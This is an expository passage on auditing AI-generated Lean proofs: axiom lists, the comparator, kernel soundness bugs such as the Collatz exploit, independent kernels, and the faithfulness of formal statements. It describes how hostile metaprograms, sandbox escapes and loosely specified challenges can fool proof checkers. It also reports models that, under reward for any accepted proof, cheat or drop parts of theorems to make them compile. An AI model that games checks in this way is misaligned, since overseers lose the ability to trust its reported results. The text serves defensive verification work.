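The first theorem is false, and `sorry` stands in for its proof. The second follows correctly from the first, so it gets a check mark. The last line prints every axiom the second theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list includes `sorryAx`, which Lean inserts wherever a proof is missing.

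A normal proof uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as one object, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. Any other axiom needs an explanation. For example, `Lean.trustCompiler` means that compiled code, rather than the kernel, did part of the calculation. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, external checkers can't check such a proof because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

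The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives a short checklist for anyone who claims to have a Lean proof. The table adds what an outside auditor needs.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The complete project, not a single file | The proof depends on code that the auditor doesn't have |
| Exact versions of Lean and its libraries | The code fails to compile elsewhere, or nobody knows whether a later bug report affects the check |
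| The full name of the main theorem and the file that contains it | The build succeeds without compiling that file |
| The list of axioms | The proof relies on `sorry` or on an axiom that someone added |
| The log of a clean rebuild | The result depends on old or altered files on the author's computer |
| Each checker and its version | The checker had a known bug |
| Who ran the check, and on what machine | The only check came from whoever generated the proof |

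In a typical Lean project called Foobar, the command `lake build` compiles whatever the file `Foobar.lean` imports. If the main proof is in a file that isn't imported, the build finishes without errors but doesn't check the proof.

The Lean version matters even when nobody edits the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind that website's claims. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems in the other 24 files now used `Classical.choice`, which the site's published axiom lists omitted. In the simplest example, Lean 4.35.0 reports two axioms for a one-line proof and Lean 4.36.0 reports three, because the newer version finds a different library proof of a fact the line needs. The theorem still means the same, but an auditor who compared the two lists without the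 version numbers might suspect tampering.

How much checking a proof needs also depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the system, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, programs that run while Lean reads the file. Tactics are metaprograms, but a metaprogram can also add a theorem to Lean's internal state without sending the proof to the kernel.

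A model can produce such code without intending to deceive. If its training rewards any proof that Lean accepts, an invalid proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet between two people about whether this will happen. The one betting that it will argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat.

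The tool lean4checker catches the simplest tricks by reading the compiled files and rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel. However, a metaprogram can do anything an ordinary program can, including altering other files, so once someone has built a hostile project without protection, later checks on the same machine may be worthless.

### Replaying a proof

EULER gives the rebuild to a separate *replayer*. Applied to a Lean proof of L3, the lemma that p and q are both even if p² = 2q², Ren's procedure would go like this:

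1. An agent registers the Lean file, everything it depends on, and the versions of the tools.
2. The replayer rebuilds the project in an isolated environment.
3. It lists the axioms behind the theorem `both_even`.
4. It returns the output, the axiom list and, if something went wrong, the class of error.
5. A central program uses this record to update the machine evidence for that version of the claim.

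As mentioned earlier, EULER gives failures of the environment and failures of the proof separate codes. For `both_even`, the distinction might work out as follows:

| What happens | Kind of failure | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded version of Mathlib is missing | Environment | Install it and replay the same file |
| The computer runs out of memory | Environment | Use a larger computer |
| The kernel rejects the proof term | Proof | Send the proof back for repair |
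| The axiom list contains `sorryAx` | Proof | Find and fill the gap |

A timeout may mean that the proof is sound but slow to check, or that a tactic is searching for a proof that doesn't exist. The record should include the time limit so that someone can repeat the run with a longer one.

Ansätze makes similar checks. It ties each result to the source code and the version of Lean, looks for placeholders, and compares the axioms with a permitted list. For the platform's published formal example, Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the source matched its recorded checksum, but they did not rerun the proof while preparing their paper. The match shows that the file has not changed since the earlier check, but it adds no evidence that Lean accepts the proof.

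### The comparator

Even a successful replay with a clean axiom list can mislead if the submitted code changes what the theorem says. Lean lets authors define their own notation and versions of standard concepts. Someone could define "even" so that every integer is even, then prove a theorem that looks exactly like L3.

The *comparator* guards against this by keeping a trusted copy of the statement apart from the submitted proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the auditor writes a file called `Challenge.lean`. For L3 it could contain:

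```
import Mathlib

theorem both_even (p q : Int) (h : p^2 = 2 * q^2) :
    Even p ∧ Even q := by
  sorry
```

The `sorry` is harmless here because the comparator needs only the statement. The other party supplies `Solution.lean`, with the same theorem and a real proof. A settings file gives the name of the theorem and the permitted axioms. The comparator then does the following:

1. It builds each file in a *sandbox*, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
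2. It exports both results to a plain format, so that it never has to load compiled files that the submitted code may have corrupted.
3. It checks that the two statements match, along with every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported proof through the kernel.

The false definition of "even" fails at step 3, although the two theorems look identical on the page. A pass means the kernel accepted the submission as a proof of the statement in the challenge file, using only the permitted axioms.

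This requires that the auditor control the challenge file and everything it imports. The auditor must not have compiled the submission beforehand, because that could have let the submission alter the challenge. The submission must also be unable to escape the sandbox. The current sandbox has a known weakness that a later version of Linux is due to fix, and the documentation gives a special launch command to work around it.

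The comparator also offers less protection when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a statement P blank and requiring a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to P. The auditor wants P to be "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove the trivial equivalence, and pass. Someone therefore has to read any definition that a solver supplies.

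The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, originally built the comparator for competitions between AI systems. The benchmark package in Reservoir's *lean eval* divides its files the same way. Solvers write in `Submission.lean` and do not edit the challenge, the settings or a fixed connecting file.

OpenAI's repository of October 2026 has a folder of challenge files, `ComparatorChallenges`, that lets an outsider check each formal proof against a short statement without reading the proof. Each file states what the Lean code proves, which isn't always the paper's main result. For the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, Buzzard found that the file states Corollary 5.4. He also wrote on Xena in November that, for many of the papers, nobody had yet run all the tests he recommends for AI-generated Lean. He had no reason to expect failures, but the challenge files only make a check possible, so a record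 should also show who ran it and what the result was.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it with 3n + 1 when it is an odd number n. For example, starting from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The project contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and *nanoda*, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

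The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, traces it to a missing check in the kernel. When processing a definition that places one data type inside another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees, the kernel could drop part of the definition unchecked. An invalid expression hidden there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows. A fault of this kind is a *soundness bug*. This one was a programming mistake and did not affect Lean's logic.

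Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz project to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it as version 4.32.2 the same day.

An author could not trigger the bug by accident in ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator makes the check that the kernel omitted. Triggering it required a metaprogram that sent a definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore gives little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in the usual way, including those in Mathlib. It gives more reason to doubt AI-generated code that nobody has read. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also worked against the comparator, which relied on the same kernel. If a record shows that such code was checked with an earlier version, it is sensible to check it again.

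Nanoda accepted the disproof for a different reason. It did inspect the hidden expression that Lean's kernel dropped, but the copy in use was a week old and wrongly accepted the expression because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, such as by writing a compiled file directly. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

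People found other faults in the same months. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so the comparator was safe from it. Security researchers found another outside the kernel, in a basic function for cutting up text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with blue check marks beside them in Lean 4.33.1. AI models are making such faults easier to find, whether to repair or exploit them.

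### What a second kernel adds

A proof term is data, so a separately written program can check it. A false proof can get past two kernels only if they share a mistake or each has a separate one. Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, doubts that independent checking has helped in practice. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the Collatz fix, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

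Evidence from the following weeks is more favourable. OpenAI staff used AI models to search Lean's kernel for faults, and Lean's developers tested many of these faults against nanoda. The table draws on de Moura's postmortem and on the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

| Fault in Lean's kernel or its supporting software | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz disproof | Only in an up-to-date version |
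| Several programming mistakes, fixed by 1 August | Yes, all of them |
| Stored results that made equality checks depend on their order | Yes, in both known exploits |
| Memory corruption on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory | Unaffected |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | No, it also accepted the false proof |

Nanoda would have stopped most of these exploits, but the faults were found by deliberate searches, so Paulson's point about ordinary use still stands. The last row shows that separately written kernels can have the same fault. The risk is greater when kernels copy each other's methods. *lean4lean*, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, also had the Collatz bug because he had carried over the official kernel's treatment of these definitions.

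A stronger safeguard is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) began such a proof for the lean4lean kernel, and the work exposed one soundness bug early on. The proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug, and de Moura says that finishing that part would have revealed the bug.

By October, another kernel had a complete proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if that set theory is consistent. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle undermine it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate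 con-leche into Rust, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows con-leche's method. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way.

Lean 4.35.0 includes these kernels. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel. `lake check --paranoid` also rechecks it with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of giving a wrong answer.

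The Lean Kernel Arena tests whether kernels accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones. Its *sonanoda* page reports that an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. Lean's developers have added the Collatz exploit to the tests. These tests should stop old bugs from returning but can't rule out new ones.

Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the statement is badly chosen. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture passed six kernel checks because the proof of what it actually stated was valid.

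### The cost of rechecking

For most projects, a second check takes little time. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines of code, in roughly 100 seconds using eight threads. The check starts from exported proof terms, so that time excludes running the tactics that produce them.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September 2026, is far larger. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hales reports that AI generated the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, has around 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years.

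Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own computer, which soon ran out of memory. In EULER's terms, this was an environment failure and gave no evidence for or against the proof. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled.

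An outside expert rebuilt the proof, but only with hardware from the company whose work he was checking. That is no reason to suspect the result, and anyone with a similar machine can repeat the build. But few mathematicians have one, so fewer people will check a proof of this size than one that compiles on a laptop. If someone finds another soundness bug, a careful auditor will also have to recheck the whole proof with the repaired kernel.

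Compiling the code also leaves some checks undone. De Moura says that the current method of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. These include the Fermat proof and a project on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, which has more than 50 million lines. The proofs that are hardest for people to read are therefore also the hardest to check with a second kernel. Lean's developers are working on compact binary exports and on incremental checking, which would let an external kernel avoid rechecking everything after each change.

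People or programs can also reduce the work by shortening a proof after an AI system has finished it. Hales gives the example of a formalization of sphere packing in 24 dimensions, which shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. An auditor can skip libraries that others have already checked. lean4checker has an option for this, and a developer in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* suggests that the comparator could treat theorems from a trusted library as axioms. It would still have to load the library's definitions. This would help with a short proof that relies heavily on Mathlib, but it would save much less on the Fermat proof, where most of the code is new.

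Paulson questions whether systems should store proof terms at all. In the design that Robin Milner introduced about half a century ago, only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", one rule at a time. The system can then discard each step, which saves a lot of memory. But an auditor has no finished proof to give to a second kernel, and has to rerun the source code to check the result again.

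## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof can pass every kernel described in the previous section and still prove the wrong theorem, because no kernel can check whether the formal statement is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the paper's author intended. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful.

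### Two small mistakes

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version much like this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The code compiles, and it defines a statement without proving it. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. It needs the conditions that a, b and c are greater than 0.

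The other mistake comes from Yanahama and Sannai. Suppose a model has to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" and doesn't specify what kind of numbers it means. Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the model can end up with this:

```
theorem three_halves : 3 / 2 = 1 := rfl
```

Lean accepts the proof, because 3/2 does equal 1 under that kind of division.

The mistake about Fermat's theorem is less dangerous than the one about 3/2. It makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it, and anyone who tries will eventually look for the reason. The statement about 3/2 is true under Lean's definitions, so no later check will fail. A mistranslation may also be easier to prove than the intended theorem, and a system that rewards any accepted proof will tend to find such cases.

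### Common mismatches

Yanahama and Sannai list five patterns from earlier studies. Here is a small example of each:

| Pattern | Intended statement | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 6 is perfect, because its smaller divisors 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6 | "Perfect" also counts 6 as a divisor of itself, so the sum is 12 |
| Missing or extra assumption | Fermat's equation has no solutions in positive whole numbers | It has no solutions in whole numbers from 0 upward |
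| Different goal | The first n odd numbers add up to n² | The first n odd numbers add up to some square |
| Misplaced quantifier | For every number there is a larger prime | Some prime is larger than every number |
| Unintended default | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/2 = 1 |

Some defaults are harder to notice than rounding. Mathlib gives many functions a value even where mathematicians leave them undefined. For example, it sets the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix to 0. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that formalized a textbook statement about nonempty sets of matrices. If such a set contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member, it also contains the identity matrix. The textbook statement implicitly assumes that the matrices are invertible, but the Lean version omitted this assumption. The set containing only the zero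 matrix then meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers independently scored the translation's faithfulness as 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so at least one missed the problem.

Another of the agent's translations contained a condition that had no effect. In the original theorem, an analytic function g has a logarithm if it is never zero and sends every loop in its domain to a loop that one can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The Lean version introduced the loop but never used it, so the second condition always held. This left the claim that every analytic function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane with 0 removed.

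### How often translations are faithful

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, measured how often such mistakes happen. An agent had to write 400 theorem statements in Lean, 100 each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The theorems came from open textbooks and lecture notes that contain no formal code, so the agent could not look up the answers.

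The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and could take up to 24 steps per theorem. It could look up names in Mathlib, get a draft from a specialized translation model, and compile its code to see the error messages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro then graded each translation that compiled, and a translation counted as faithful if both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

Of the 400 translations, 358 (89.5%) compiled and 242 (60.5%) counted as faithful, so nearly a third of those that compiled did not count as faithful. The faithful share varied by subject, with 82% in complex analysis and 49% in real analysis.

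These figures depend on the model judges. A Lean expert reviewed 138 of the accepted translations and disagreed with the judges on only three. But the expert could see the judges' scores and did not review the rejected translations, some of which may have been faithful.

*Beyond Compilation* fills that gap with 227 statements from the same textbooks. The agent's results were similar. Reviewers who could not see the judges' grades read all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges failed. A majority of the reviewers found a real error in 54 and judged the other 13 faithful. So at least 54 of the 198 translations that compiled, or 27%, were wrong.

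The experiment also shows how some of the errors arise. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 counted as faithful and 9 had the wrong meaning. When it could compile its code and read the errors, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 counted as faithful and 76 had the wrong meaning. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can remove part of the theorem. With compiler feedback, about 83% of runs that took one or two steps gave a faithful result, compared with 12% of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements probably take more steps anyway, but a long run is still a useful warning that the translation may be unfaithful.

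Newer models do much better on this material. The last two rows of the table are for *Turing Agent* (2026), a system tested on theorems from theoretical computer science. Judging methods differ between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Translator | Statements | Compiled | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, no tools | 400 from textbooks | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with all tools | 400 from textbooks | 89.5% | 60.5% |
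| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 227 from textbooks | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 227 from textbooks | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| Turing Agent with GLM-5.3 | Theoretical computer science | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| Turing Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Theoretical computer science | 99.3% | 61.5% |

The 83.3% probably understates how well GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did. Two stronger models reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real errors in only four. But nobody rechecked the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, one of the reviewing models was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training.

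Zhang and colleagues explain why a judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong. Suppose the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

With f and m both at 10%, about 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors if 30% of the translations are wrong. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, about 8% of the rejections are real errors and the rest are false alarms.

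When a trusted formal version of a statement already exists, a program can check a new one by trying to prove that the two imply each other. *AIProver* (2026) reports this test on 18,747 statements from Mathlib, which Claude Opus 5 translated from prose back into Lean. About 88% compiled, and the program proved 75% of those equivalent to the originals. The true share may be higher, because the program can fail to find a proof of equivalence that exists. New research usually has no trusted formal version, so this test is of little help there.

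Experts corrected AI-drafted material for a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science. According to *FormalTCS* (2026), they revised 31% of the formal theorem statements, which Lean can't check for intended meaning, but only 15% of the formal proofs.

Relying on model judges alone can go badly wrong. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta had checked faithfulness mainly with other AI models. Members of the Lean community then read the code. One of them looked at a book in which Meta had counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error.

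### Lean Compass

Human review is more reliable, but a large project can have thousands of declarations. Yanahama and Sannai built *Lean Compass*, part of their tool Lean Atlas, to find the declarations that can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem.

Every declaration in Lean has a *type* and a *value*. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type gives the kind of object it defines, and its value is the content of the definition. Declaration A has a *type dependency* on declaration B if B appears in A's type, and a *value dependency* if B appears only in A's value.

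Here is a small project that proves 6 is a perfect number:

```
def divisorSum (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  ((List.range n).filter (fun d => n % d == 0)).sum

def IsPerfect (n : Nat) : Prop := divisorSum n = n

theorem sum_six : divisorSum 6 = 6 := by decide

theorem six_perfect : IsPerfect 6 := sum_six
```

The first definition adds up the divisors of n that are smaller than n. The theorem `six_perfect` has a type dependency on `IsPerfect`, which appears in its statement, and a value dependency on `sum_six`, which appears only in its proof.

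Lean Compass ignores value dependencies that start from a theorem and keeps all the others. It then searches the graph:

1. It puts the chosen theorem on a review list.
2. For each declaration on the list, it adds everything that the type mentions.
3. If the declaration is a definition, it also adds everything that the value mentions.
4. It repeats the last two steps until nothing new appears.
5. It adds every axiom in the project.

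Declarations from Lean's standard library and Mathlib never go on the list, because Yanahama and Sannai treat them as trusted. Starting from `six_perfect`, the search adds `IsPerfect` and then `divisorSum`. It never reaches `sum_six`.

Skipping `sum_six` is safe because a lemma used only inside a proof can't change the final statement that the kernel checks. If the author had misstated the lemma as `divisorSum 6 = 7`, the kernel would have rejected its proof. The search keeps any definition that the final statement uses, even if the proof uses it too.

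Skipping `divisorSum` would be unsafe. If someone replaced its value with plain `n`, every number would be perfect, but the text of `six_perfect` would look the same and the kernel would still accept both theorems. Lean Compass therefore follows the values of definitions but not those of theorems. Axioms go on the list because nobody has proved them, and a false one could undermine any proof.

Yanahama and Sannai conclude that if everything on the list, Lean's library and Mathlib are all right, then the chosen theorem means what it should. They claim nothing about the declarations left out, so someone who wants to quote `sum_six` as a result has to run the search again with `sum_six` as a chosen theorem.

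In a project on Brownian motion, a model of continuous random movement, one main theorem is that a process the project constructs is a Brownian motion. The theorem and the project declarations it depends on, directly or indirectly, total 227. Lean Compass reduces these to 14 by removing the 213 that matter only to proofs.

Yanahama and Sannai tested six projects, with these results for the main theorems they chose:

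| Project | Average cut | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | 99% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Carleson | 96.2% | 88.1–99.7% |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 89.1–99.0% |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69.0% | 37.0–96.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (a human-led project) | 59.8% | 30.4–96.8% |
| XMSS (cryptography) | 27.3% | 11.1–51.1% |

The first three projects consist mostly of lemmas for long proofs of statements that are easy to express with Mathlib's definitions. For the version of the prime number theorem with 309 declarations, the reader has only the theorem itself left to read. XMSS formalizes security bounds for a kind of digital signature, and its theorems are about objects that the project defines. In one case, Lean Compass reduced the number of declarations to read only from nine to eight.

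The test counted declarations but did not measure how long people take to review them. Fourteen unfamiliar definitions from probability theory could take longer to review than a hundred simple ones. The reviewer also has to start from the right theorem, since a careful review of a minor lemma doesn't show that anyone has formalized the main result.

### Formal statements in practice

The code that accompanies a paper may not attempt its main theorem. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were still incomplete.

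One of them is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra from 1960. The paper's Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that corollary impressive, but an auditor who saw only the paper's title and a successful Lean check would think that Lean had checked much more. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer suspects that the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. A verification record could prevent this confusion by stating which numbered result in the paper the Lean theorem matches.

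Even when the code does state the main theorem, the statement can be very long. The classification of finite simple groups sorts the building blocks of all finite groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification, with its statement in the AI-written library Tau Ceti. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti code. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of these as the definitions that matter, a reduction of about 98%, which is comparable to the best results from Lean Compass. But 5,600 lines is still a lot to read, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

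He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that an AI system proved it. A proof does rule out some mistakes. If the library defined one sporadic group wrongly and so left the real one off the list, the classification would be false, and nobody could prove it. But a proof doesn't rule out an extra group on the list, because "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true. Nor does it rule out a definition of "simple" that is too narrow, because the theorem would then cover fewer groups and still be true.

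A conjecture lacks even this support. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, that uses more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so confidence in the statement depends on people reading those lines or proving other theorems with the same definitions.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in three dimensions. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI then published a write-up, a paper and Lean code. The code, described in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves two theorems for every positive viscosity. The first is that, in ordinary space, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which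 no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The second is the same kind of result for a space that repeats periodically, without the condition on energy. OpenAI identifies these as two of the alternatives in the Millennium Prize problem.

Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness", and Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they object to treating the code as a check of the paper, which is more than 120 pages long.

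Their simplest example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted the model's proof, but the written proof is still wrong.

OpenAI's paper and code also differ. Lemma 8.6 concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a function of two periodic variables and N is the derivative in one fixed direction. The paper bounds the derivatives of the solution φ up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem gives a weaker bound, which uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

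The gap comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave's size by up to about |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by about 1 + |k|. Each bounded derivative of F cancels about one factor of |k|. With m + 4 derivatives, three factors are left over, so the terms shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of pairs at distance about r from the origin is proportional to r, so the total behaves like a sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and a fourth power, so its sum is also finite. This calculation suggests that the paper's stronger bound is correct, but Lean hasn't checked it.

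The second difference is in an argument that two solutions with the same starting conditions and force must be equal. Both versions bound the effect of pressure within a region of radius R:

- Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

C is a constant, B measures the size of the difference between the two velocities, and A measures how sharply that difference varies in space. The last terms agree once one multiplies out the factor 1/R. The first terms differ because the Lean proof uses a different argument that introduces A, and one can't recover the paper's bound from it.

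None of this shows an error in the paper. Hansen explains in Reed (2026), *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift*, that the team is not calling the written proof either wrong or correct, although the headline calls the mismatch an error.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask separately whether Lean has accepted a proof of the formal theorem, whether that theorem is the intended one, and whether the formal proof supports the written proof.

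| Case | Formal theorem proved? | Intended theorem? | Written proof supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's theorem with 0 allowed | No, because it is false | No | No |
| Faulty proof about p(x) | Yes | Yes | No, and it is wrong |
| Lech's conjecture | Yes | No, only Corollary 5.4 | At most the part leading to the corollary |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | Yes | Yes, if its definitions match the prize problem | Not at the two bounds above |

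A defender of OpenAI can reply that the repository offers formalizations of the paper's "results". If that means the two main theorems, the code does what OpenAI claims, and someone who wants to know whether solutions can break down doesn't need the formal proof to match the paper's argument. People who formalize proofs by hand also change arguments. In the Carleson project, for example, the code used a different theorem from the one in the plan. The mismatch in Lemma 8.6 also looks easy to repair. The Lean proof reaches the main theorem with the weaker bound, so the paper could probably use that bound too, or someone could formalize the stronger one.

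These replies support the theorem but not every lemma in the paper. Other mathematicians may use the bound in Lemma 8.6 in their own work, where the extra derivative could matter. For them, the lemma remains an unverified claim until a referee or a formal proof confirms it. Reed quotes Fabian Circelli's warning: "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

Theo, the system from *Beyond the Library*, limits human review to the theorem statements that a formalization exports and the published results that it imports as axioms, a scope that *Beyond the Library* compares to that of peer review. Reviewing these is a sensible way to check that a formal theorem is the intended one, but it doesn't cover the reasoning in the source paper. That would require a step-by-step translation, like the one ProofFlow attempts, and someone to compare each formal step with its source.

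### Can translation be made reliable?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate faithfully. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, …. For a particular number e, its author defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

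The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if nₑ does. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This gives nₑ = 0 and r = 1, so the code compiles and proves an identity about a value of r that the textbook doesn't define.

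A translator that never makes this mistake must know whether nₑ exists. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can always decide this when there are at least nine variables x₁, …, xₖ:

1. By results that grew out of Hilbert's tenth problem, there is a polynomial in e, n and nine further variables that equals 0 for some choice of those nine exactly when computer program number e halts on input n.
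2. If the textbook uses this polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when program e runs forever on at least one input.
3. A translator that could always tell whether nₑ exists could therefore tell whether any given program halts on every input.

Turing proved that no program can always decide whether another program halts on a given input. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder, because even a machine that could answer every question of Turing's kind could not always do it. Bastounis and colleagues construct definitions at every higher level of difficulty by adding more alternating "for every" and "there exists" conditions. This is what they mean by their informal claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

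The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. It also gives no estimate of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The errors that Zhang and colleagues found had much simpler causes, such as a missing assumption or a condition that had no effect, and newer models make fewer of them. The difficulty in the textbook example is a mathematical question about whether a number exists, which people have no general method for answering either.

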